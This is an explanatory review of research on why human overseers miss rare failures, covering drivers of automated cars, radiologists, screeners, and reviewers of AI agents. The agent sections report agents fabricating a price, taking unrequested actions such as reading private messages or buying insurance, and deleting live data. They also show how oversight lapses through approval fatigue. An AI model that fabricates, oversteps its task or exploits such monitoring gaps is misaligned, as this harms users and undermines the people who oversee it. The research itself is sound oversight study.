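Driving researchers have tested far more takeovers than researchers in any other field, mostly after a takeover request. Mole and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of takeover times in which drivers generally responded more slowly when they had another task to do, though a listening-only task made little difference. Drivers who did not expect a request took about one second longer than drivers who had already experienced one. Response times also varied more in conditions where responses were slower.

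A second task has a less consistent effect on the quality of the takeover. Mole and colleagues cite one model that even predicts a longer minimum time to collision for drivers doing a second task. They suggest that these drivers may compensate for starting late by steering harder, which would help them avoid the obstacle ahead but not necessarily a car in the next lane.

Much of this research uses simulators, where drivers have responded later, driven less well manually and swerved more aggressively after a period of automation. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) call these effects "automation aftereffects" in the paper of that name. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) looked for similar effects in real cars on a test track and on public roads. The participants believed that the car was driving itself or helping them to drive, but the experimenters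 were simulating the automation.

After switching off full automation, drivers generally drove about as well as in a comparison without automation. Pipkorn's study did not confirm the severe delays that others had found in simulators. The use of real cars, the early takeover requests and the system's assumed abilities may explain the difference.

However, for up to 15 seconds after the request, her drivers looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers did. When asked to take over, people look at the instrument panel, find the controls and switch the system off, all of which takes their eyes off the road. Someone can therefore respond promptly to a request and still miss a hazard that appears ten seconds later.

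### Takeovers without a warning

The clearest evidence that people can watch a silent failure and not respond is *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a Volvo test-track study in which 28 percent of drivers crashed into an object they were looking at. The car ahead swerved away about three seconds before the test car would reach the object, which left drivers some time to brake or steer but little time to consider whether the car would do it for them. Some of the drivers had attended a class about a week earlier on the system's limits and the situations to look out for. All of them worked for Volvo, although none worked on developing automated driving.

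In models of braking, a driver normally brakes once enough evidence has built up that a collision is coming, such as the car ahead growing larger in the windscreen. Mole and colleagues describe research on silent failures of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Drivers braked later than in manual driving. Two versions of the model reproduced this delay. In one, evidence builds up more slowly. In the other, drivers ignore any growth in the image of the car ahead that they expect the automation to handle. The second version would explain how the Volvo drivers could look at the object and still not act in time.

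Drivers also prepare for hazards later when the car is partly automated. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most drivers responded to hazards in advance when driving manually. When they supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed, they made their first relevant manoeuvre later, with less time left before a collision. It is less clear whether partial automation makes drivers look away from the road more, as Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings on glances and workload in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

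Drivers do much better when they know the system will fail. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019), 30 people each faced 12 silent failures in a moving simulator. At each failure, the automation switched off and the steering wheel turned by 0.2 degrees, so the car began to drift very slightly. Only a symbol on the dashboard showed that the system was off. Every driver eventually caught every failure, but drivers who were also playing a game on a touchscreen took longer and left their lane significantly more often.

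The perfect detection rate is compatible with the Volvo result. Louw and colleagues told drivers in writing that the automation would fail without warning, and it failed every one to three minutes. Drivers who respond late to a slow drift on a motorway also have time to recover, unlike drivers approaching a stationary car.

In one simulator experiment, Hopkins (2019, *Human Automation Coordination*) gave some drivers a takeover request six seconds before a failure, others a continuous display of how reliable the automation was, and others neither. Drivers took over better with either kind of display than with none.

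Hopkins also varied whether the surroundings gave any clue that a failure was coming. When they did, drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and understood the situation better. For these failures, the continuous display seemed to work better than the request, probably because it let drivers prepare before the last six seconds. Warnings may therefore help partly by telling people that they will soon have to take over, which they might also learn from the road or from a display.

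### A model of silent steering failures

Mole and colleagues used their experiment on silent steering failures to build a model that predicts how much time drivers will have left when they take over. They ran 192 trials with each of 20 people, using 28 kinds of failure that ranged from sharp errors to barely noticeable drift. In half the trials, the driver also had to listen for and count target letters.

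The model measures the severity of a failure by *F*, the number of seconds before the car would leave the lane if the driver did nothing. A low *F* is a severe failure. *L* is 1 if the driver has the listening task and 0 otherwise. For an average driver, the model gives:

average time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × *F* − 0.10 × *L* − 0.01 × *F* × *L*

spread = 0.085 × *F*^0.96 × 1.1^*L*

The spread is the standard deviation of the time left when the same driver faces the same failure repeatedly. About two-thirds of that driver's takeovers should fall within one standard deviation of the average. Putting two severities into the formulas gives these results, in seconds:

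| Time available (*F*) | Listening task | Reaction time | Time left | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| 6 | No | 3.51 | 2.49 | 0.47 |
| 6 | Yes | 3.67 | 2.33 | 0.52 |

For each extra second drivers had before reaching the edge, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to react, which left 0.36 seconds more margin. Their distance from the edge when they reacted also varied. These results are what we would expect if people respond to accumulated error, because a small drift takes longer to add up to an error worth correcting.

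The listening task slowed drivers by only about a tenth of a second on average and made their responses slightly more variable. With the same time left, drivers also turned the wheel about 12 percent less while counting letters. A late takeover normally calls for harder steering, but distracted drivers started later and steered less than drivers usually would in that situation.

To represent differences between people, the model uses different numbers in its formulas for each driver. One driver may be slow in general, another may be slow only in gradual failures, and a third may be fast on average but erratic. Mole and colleagues then simulated many new drivers and counted a takeover as too late if less than half a second remained.

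The formulas imply that an average driver with two seconds available and no second task would be too late about once in 2,000 failures. Across the simulated population, the predicted rate was 1.3 percent, or about once in 77. Most of the predicted danger therefore comes from drivers who are slower or more erratic than average, and a calculation based on the average driver would miss almost all of it. With the listening task, the predicted rate rose to 4.4 percent.

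These figures are a best case because the simulated road had no traffic, and drivers were looking ahead and had learned to expect the car to drift. Mole and colleagues also tested the effect of adding one second to the response for surprise, an estimate taken from research on takeover requests. With that delay, more than 75 percent of failures ended outside the lane when the car stopped turning on a typical rural or motorway bend. One second is a rough guess for silent failures, but its effect is far larger than that of the listening task.

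None of these driving experiments tested people who supervise driverless cars for a living, and the Volvo study excluded test drivers. Professional safety drivers have more training than the volunteers, but they also spend months watching the car drive without problems. Mole and colleagues point out that their simulator did not move or make engine noise, which may have slowed detection because drivers normally feel and hear a car begin to go wrong. Remote operators, who watch the car on a screen from another building, might also lack these cues.

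## Why are rare problems missed even by people looking for them?

The drivers in Louw and colleagues' study faced a failure every one to three minutes and caught them all. Most overseers wait far longer for a critical case. Rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of problems, even when the problems are in plain view and there is no time limit. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

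Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) first demonstrated in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They hardly ever reported a tool that wasn't there.

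### Radiologists and airport screeners

Volunteers have little at stake, so *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists at their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where prevalence was 50 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers at work but only 12 percent in the session. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, so those seven can't have been especially hard to see.

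The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should be more motivated at work, where they believe a patient depends on them. But people may also try harder when they know researchers are scoring every answer, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found the prevalence effect in 125 new US airport security officers (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013). The officers searched three sets of simulated bags in which at most 5 percent contained threats, then a set in which half did. By the last set they had also had more practice, and they received feedback during it, either of which could have affected detection. Experience may reduce the effect somewhat. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, medical professionals looking for cancerous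 blood cells showed a weaker effect than trained novices.

The effect also appears when people get only a brief look. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), people watching dashcam videos missed hazards more than twice as often when hazards appeared in 4 percent of the videos as when they appeared in 50 percent.

Detection keeps getting worse as an item's frequency drops below 1 percent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of that gap could arise because the rare items were different objects and perhaps harder to recognise. In the underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item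 effect* (2014), detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. This could matter for overseers because a particular kind of failure may be much rarer than failures in general.

### Sensitivity and criterion

People could miss rare targets more often than common ones either because they see them less well or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that the person finds each case suspicious to some degree, and that these levels of suspicion form one bell curve for problem cases and another for normal cases. Problem cases look more suspicious on average, but the curves overlap. The person reports a problem whenever the suspicion passes some cutoff.

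Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H* (the share of problems that the person reports) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of normal cases that the person reports):

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

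The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

When the criterion is 0, the cutoff lies halfway between the curves, and an overseer with a sensitivity of 2 misses about 16 percent of problems and raises false alarms on about 16 percent of normal cases. If the criterion moves to 0.8, misses rise to about 42 percent and false alarms fall to about 4 percent. The overseer can still distinguish problems from normal cases equally well, but now needs stronger evidence to report one. The table shows the results of several criteria for 10,000 cases, of which 100 contain a problem.

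| Criterion | Problems missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| 0.4 | 27 | 800 | 827 |
| 0.8 | 42 | 356 | 398 |
| 2.3 | 90 | 5 | 95 |

Raising the criterion when problems are rare therefore prevents a lot of errors. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* compares this with looking for lions in a city park, where someone who glimpses something light brown is right not to shout. The best criterion depends on the prevalence, *p*, and on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, *k*:

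best *c* = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *k*)] ÷ *d′*

With a prevalence of 1 percent and a sensitivity of 2, the best criterion is 2.3 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. It is 0.8 if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, and 0 if a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. An overseer with a criterion of 0.8 is acting as if a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is far too low if a miss kills someone and a false alarm wastes five minutes.

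Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, provide a clean test because their 380 participants saw the same 16 pictures containing guns in both conditions. Participants found 94.6 percent of the guns when half of all pictures contained one, and 86.1 percent when 4 percent did. False alarms fell from 1.3 to 0.4 percent. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a sensitivity of about 3.8 at high prevalence and 3.7 at low, and a criterion that rises from 0.31 to 0.78.

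The radiologists' results are less clear. Their false alarm rate was 27 percent in the laboratory and 20 percent at work, a difference that could be due to chance. By the same formulas, their criterion rose by about 0.44 at work, but their sensitivity also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. They may therefore also have searched less thoroughly at work, though these figures are rough because they pool radiologists who may each have had a different criterion.

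### Stopping the search sooner

People give up sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that prevalence changed people's decision criterion and how long they took to answer that nothing was there, but not their sensitivity or how long they took when they found a target. They concluded that a separate quitting threshold determines how long people search before they stop. In Goodhew and Edwards' experiment, people took about 2.3 seconds to decide that a picture contained no gun when guns were common, and 1.8 seconds when guns were rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking studies that also found that searchers look at fewer objects when targets are rare.

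People who stop searching early can't report objects they never looked at, whether dangerous or harmless, so stopping early tends to reduce both hits and false alarms. Requiring more evidence before reporting an object (a higher criterion) has much the same effect, so overall error rates can't cleanly separate the two mechanisms. Their relative importance probably varies between tasks. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect in moving displays to how much evidence people require, not to early stopping.

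Searching for longer doesn't help much if people are looking for the wrong thing. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which radiologists searched lung scans for small white nodules. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, and only four of the 24 radiologists reported it. Wolfe also describes how finding one target can make people less likely to report a second in the same image. An overseer who finds a minor fault in an agent's work could miss a serious one in the same way.

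### Why feedback can make people miss more

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between conditions where targets appeared in 1 to 30 percent of cases and conditions where they appeared in 40 to 60 percent. At low prevalence, the criterion, meaning how much evidence people needed before reporting a target, was on average 1.80 standard deviations higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, fell by an average of 0.13 standard deviations (−0.11 to 0.37), which is compatible with no change. The shift in criterion was larger when the gap in prevalence was larger, and it did not differ reliably between novices and professionals.

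The figure of 1.80 may be too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. They think the smaller studies' larger shifts more likely reflect real differences between the studies. But bias would have to be enormous to produce the whole effect.

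The shift was also about 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that told people after every case whether they were right than in studies without feedback. This estimate is uncertain, because its confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86 and the meta-analysis tested 24 such relationships, about one of which would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. But experiments that varied feedback directly support it. In 2022, Wolfe had 803 people judge whether pictures of skin showed cancer or a harmless mole. With feedback, they missed more cancers at 20 percent prevalence than at 50 percent. Without feedback, the difference disappeared and even reversed slightly. In the blood cell experiment, low prevalence also had little effect on the criterion without feedback.

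Accurate feedback can make people worse at finding rare targets, because most of it confirms that they were right to find nothing. Suppose the overseer with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0 reviews 1,000 cases, 20 of which contain a problem. The overseer will hear about roughly 155 false alarms and only three misses, and anyone trying to make fewer mistakes would learn from this to report fewer problems. The overseer also learns to expect nothing after hundreds of confirmations that nothing was there. Wolfe and colleagues noticed in 2005 that searchers slowed down after mistakes and sped up after successes, so a long run of successes may also lead people to stop searching sooner.

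Without feedback, people have to guess how common targets are, and some may suspect that they are overlooking them. But the effect also occurs without feedback. Goodhew and Edwards gave none after the practice trials and still found more misses when targets were rare. In the meta-analysis, feedback summaries at the end of a block of cases didn't enlarge the shift, but all six of those estimates came from one publication, so it is too early to recommend summaries on that basis.

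### Remedies and their price

Warning people that targets are rare but important does not seem to be enough, and several more elaborate remedies have failed too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and other researchers tried in 2007, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Detection improved only when the researchers interrupted long stretches in which targets were rare and people got no feedback with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback.

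The bursts also increased false alarms, as expected if they work by lowering the criterion. In the earlier table, lowering the criterion from 0.8 to 0.4 catches 15 more problems but adds 444 false alarms, or about 30 for each extra problem caught. That is probably worthwhile for cancers but not for spelling mistakes. The benefit may also wear off, since Scientific American describes the burst as a "booster shot" that protects people for a while. Wolfe reported some evidence that it helps airport screeners but had not yet been able to test it in radiology.

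False feedback has a similar drawback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers told people they had missed targets when they had not, or exaggerated how many they had missed. Detection improved in one experiment, but in a mammogram task people became too ready to report cancer. An employer who tried this would have to deceive its overseers, who might stop believing any feedback once they found out. Rewards don't require deception. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) gave people more points for finding rarer targets, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

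Adding a second overseer can reduce misses with fewer false alarms than lowering a single overseer's criterion would cause. Suppose two overseers, each with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0.8, review every case independently, and either can stop a case by reporting it. Both miss the same problem about 18 percent of the time, and at least one raises a false alarm on about 7 percent of normal cases. A single overseer who lowered the criterion enough to miss only 18 percent of problems would raise false alarms on about 14 percent of normal cases.

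This calculation assumes the two people's mistakes are unrelated. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost random, which suggests that a second person would often catch them. Misses of hard-to-see targets were more systematic, so two people would tend to miss the same ones. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite a laboratory mammogram task in which double reading significantly reduced misses. The pairs who failed to improve in 2007 had worked together, which may have made their judgments less independent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets into the work did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

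Training could in principle improve sensitivity, which would reduce misses without adding false alarms. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of safe item rather than threats. Knowing what is normal should help when nobody can list every possible threat, but the evidence comes from novices in a simulated task.

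### From images to an AI system's work

A radiologist reading a mammogram searches a single image for something visible. An AI agent's work may run to thousands of lines, and the serious fault may be a missing safety check, which the reviewer can spot only by knowing what the agent was supposed to do. The reviewer can also run a test or ask for an explanation before deciding, whereas most people in search experiments can only answer yes or no.

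Some reviewers watch a system as it runs instead of judging finished work. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* tested a task closer to that job. Participants watched an array of changing colours and had two seconds to respond whenever an item turned green, which happened either 60 or 10 times in 15 minutes. Even in the rare condition, targets appeared far more often than problems would with a reliable agent.

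Reviewers of AI work also rarely get prompt, complete feedback. If they stop a harmless change, a colleague may complain within the hour, but a missed fault can take months to surface. This imbalance would probably raise their criterion for flagging a fault, as accurate feedback does in the laboratory. Reviewers who get no feedback may instead lower it. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified ambiguous items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people broadened their definition of it to include items they would previously have left out. A reviewer in that position might flag more and more trivial faults, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

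Reviewing an agent's decisions takes more judgement than looking for a gun in a picture, so the size and even the direction of the effect are uncertain for overseers. The risk that they stop looking too early is more straightforward, because it closely resembles the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

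## How well do people catch serious errors by AI agents?

People who oversee AI agents miss many serious errors, even in experiments where errors are common. When between a third and a half of an agent's work was faulty, overseers caught roughly 40 to 60 percent of the faults. In the one experiment where faults were close to truly rare, they caught 14 percent. These experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and most are small. The faults range from a clearly dangerous computer command to an unrequested travel insurance policy.

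### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised a coding agent through six short tasks, such as merging class timetables or adding up members' bills. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to run a set of automatic checks and could submit the work only once it passed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

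The researchers had decided in advance how good the agent's code would be in each of the six tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained a silent defect but passed the checks, and in two it failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Each of the two rounds included one task of each kind, and after the first round participants saw how their solutions had done.

Participants resolved 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with usable data. Visible failures were hard to ignore because code that failed the checks could not proceed.

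Some defects were far harder to catch than others. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. In the timetable task, the code merged classes that ran back to back, and only 1 of 12 people fixed it. The overall figure of 39 percent therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers wrote.

### Feeling careful, checking, and finding the defect

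Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work. Participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 after each task.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check the work, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

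People often felt careful and checked a fair amount without finding anything. Participants gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 on 34 (79 percent) of the 43 failed silent-defect tasks they rated. They were barely more confident when they succeeded. Average confidence was 4.08 in the timetable task, which almost everyone failed. Seeing their first-round results did not make people significantly less confident in the second round.

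The records of what participants did show where the checking broke down.

| How far the participant got | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. They most often missed defects because they relied on generic checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In the billing task, even a sensible test could miss the defect. A cancelled charge gave the right answer, but a charge followed by an equal refund should have come to zero and did not. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant, rather like the drivers who crashed into an object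 they were looking at.

Detection improved from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. People recognised the defect more often, although they did not check more often. One participant explained that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Overseers at work rarely get such a complete list of their mistakes an hour into the job, so the first-round figure probably better reflects ordinary oversight. The stakes were low, though, and another participant admitted trying less hard because of that.

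### What went with success

Skill at the underlying task helped. Beginners in Python resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. These percentages are rough because the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that delegating work to an agent often is not enough to teach people to catch its mistakes.

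People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of that difference must come from the extra time it takes to fix a defect and test the repair after finding it. Successful participants also went without typing for 62 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for unsuccessful ones. They may have been reading or thinking, so measuring engagement by keystrokes could rank the best overseers last.

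Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were useful only for comparing a person with themselves. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than people who gave themselves low ratings. Participants gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

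Participants' heart rate and breathing, recorded by their watches, did not differ reliably between caught and missed defects. Participants as a whole fixed their eyes on fewer points per minute in the tasks where they resolved the defect, but the 16 people with one success and one failure fixed their eyes on more points per minute in the task where they succeeded.

### After a visible failure

A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained statistically significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive because only six people contributed to the lower figure.

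Participants resolved 39 percent of silent defects that came earlier in the round than the visible failure, which is another reason to doubt the 9 percent figure. If a visible failure sharpened people's attention and one correct task let it lapse again, detection should have fallen back to about 39 percent, so the lower figure is probably at least partly due to chance. The paper's totals also differ by one task. Elsewhere it gives a rate of 40 percent for all silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35 rather than 13.

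### Agents that use a computer

Programmers can test code, but someone who sends an agent to find information on the web usually gets an answer and a trace (a record of the agent's steps with explanations and screenshots). *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in these traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web.

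In an initial study, participants asked an AI agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a trace, using a set of answers of which two-thirds were wrong. People caught 39 percent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart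 makes the process easy to follow but doesn't show whether the agent carried out each step properly.

For the main experiment, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and compared it with the ordinary trace. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Overall accuracy was 73 percent with the ordinary trace and 77 percent with the new interface. The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 percent) in both conditions, so the whole gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new interface.

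When people found an error, they found it faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds compared with 271. The interface also seems to have made people more confident when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 7, at an average of 4.82 with the new interface and 3.64 with the ordinary trace. With so few people, the true difference in confidence could be close to zero. If there is a difference, green ticks may explain it, because the interface ticked off a requirement whenever the agent's own account listed it as met.

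### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied websites designed to trick people, for example with a consent box that is already ticked. They built 16 tasks, each with a different manipulation. Each of 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, for the other eight. They could pause the recording, signal approval by letting it continue, or signal disagreement by skipping the task.

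| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

Supervisors did better than people working alone on 10 of the 16 manipulations and worse on two. On the remaining four, everyone avoided the manipulation, whether supervising or working alone. The paper reports 14 improvements because it includes those four ties.

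Much of the improvement came from caution. Supervisors often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they had never identified. That strategy cannot fail in an experiment where every task contains a manipulation, but on ordinary websites it would produce many false alarms. The choice of agent may also explain part of the improvement, because Tang and colleagues used the most robust of six agents, and it often paused for confirmation before sensitive steps.

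Supervisors reported noticing slightly fewer manipulations than people working alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent chose or the tab it opened. Hopkins' drivers used clues in their surroundings to prepare for a failure, but a supervisor who follows the agent's cursor may never see such clues.

### Approving actions one at a time

Many agents ask for permission before they act. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how people without a software background handle these requests. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 (39 percent) went beyond them.

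The 34 people who approved or denied every action blocked 60 percent of the unrequested actions and about 6 percent of the necessary ones. In signal detection theory, these rates give a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.66, which means people leaned towards approval even though more than a third of the actions were unrequested. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

However, these 34 people allowed some actions much more often than others. Thirty allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 allowed it to read private messages, and 7 allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have wanted the flight confirmed, or the $12 travel insurance that 12 of them approved. Yan classed these actions as overreach because the task did not call for them, whether or not the user minded.

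Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had mostly chosen rules that told the assistant to ask, and they had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan recruited extra participants only for this group.

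### One dangerous command per session

In all these experiments, problems were hundreds of times more common than a good agent's serious errors are likely to be. The closest thing to a test of true rarity is an experiment by Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

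The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. An automatic checker, which Anthropic was about to make the default for most customers, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17 percent of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more requests rejected it about 5 percent of the time. Fewer than one in 50 of the requests this second group saw was dangerous.

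| What people supervised | How common the problems were | Problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative websites | Every task | 25% to 100%, depending on the manipulation |
| Web research, main experiment | 1 answer in 2 | 54% |
| Everyday assistant, each action approved by hand | 7 actions in 18 | 60% |
| Coding agent, silent defects | 1 task in 3, and another 1 in 3 failed visibly | 39% |
| Coding agent, dangerous command | 1 request per session | 14% |

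The detection rate was lowest for the rarest problem, as the low-prevalence effect would predict, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to rarity. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code, so a destroyed database would not have harmed them. The test also had no comparison in which the same commands appeared more often. The fall from 17 to 5 percent is hard to interpret too, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who got through 50 requests may have become careless, or they may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

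These commands were obviously dangerous, unlike a silent defect in a billing function, which takes some thought to find, so subtlety is not a good explanation. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers rejected. If they rejected those nearly as often as the dangerous ones, they were barely distinguishing between the two.

### Approval and interruption in everyday use

Outside experiments, people approve almost every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93 percent approval rate, and the company's later article reports 97 percent.

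These figures alone do not show bad oversight. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which are harmful. An overseer who rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97 percent, and so does one who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves every harmful one. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, so the experiment with planted commands is much stronger evidence than the approval rate. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They add that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and not a real preference.

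Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for a whole piece of work. In many of these cases, users may have changed their minds rather than caught an error, but the rejections show that people read at least some of what they are asked to approve. However, approval rates exclude everyone who has turned approval requests off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

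Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic checker. This does not show that manual approval caused the difference, because people choose their own mode and may base that choice on the job. The sessions show that people approve damaging actions in real work, but not how often, because the sample included only flagged sessions.

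Another Anthropic study looked at how people's habits change with experience. According to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, the use of automatic approval rises from about 20 percent among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40 percent among those with at least 750. The rate at which people interrupt the agent also rises, from 5 to about 9 percent. Experienced users seem to stop checking each step and instead watch the agent and step in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt more during complex tasks.

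That could be a sensible way to use limited attention, or it could be an artefact. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, points out that manual approval was still the default at the time, so some of the shift may come from people adjusting the product to suit them. People who dislike working this way may also stop long before their 750th session. An interruption may mean that the user spotted a serious error or merely thought of something else to ask for. Like the approval rate, the interruption rate doesn't show whether overseers made the right decision.

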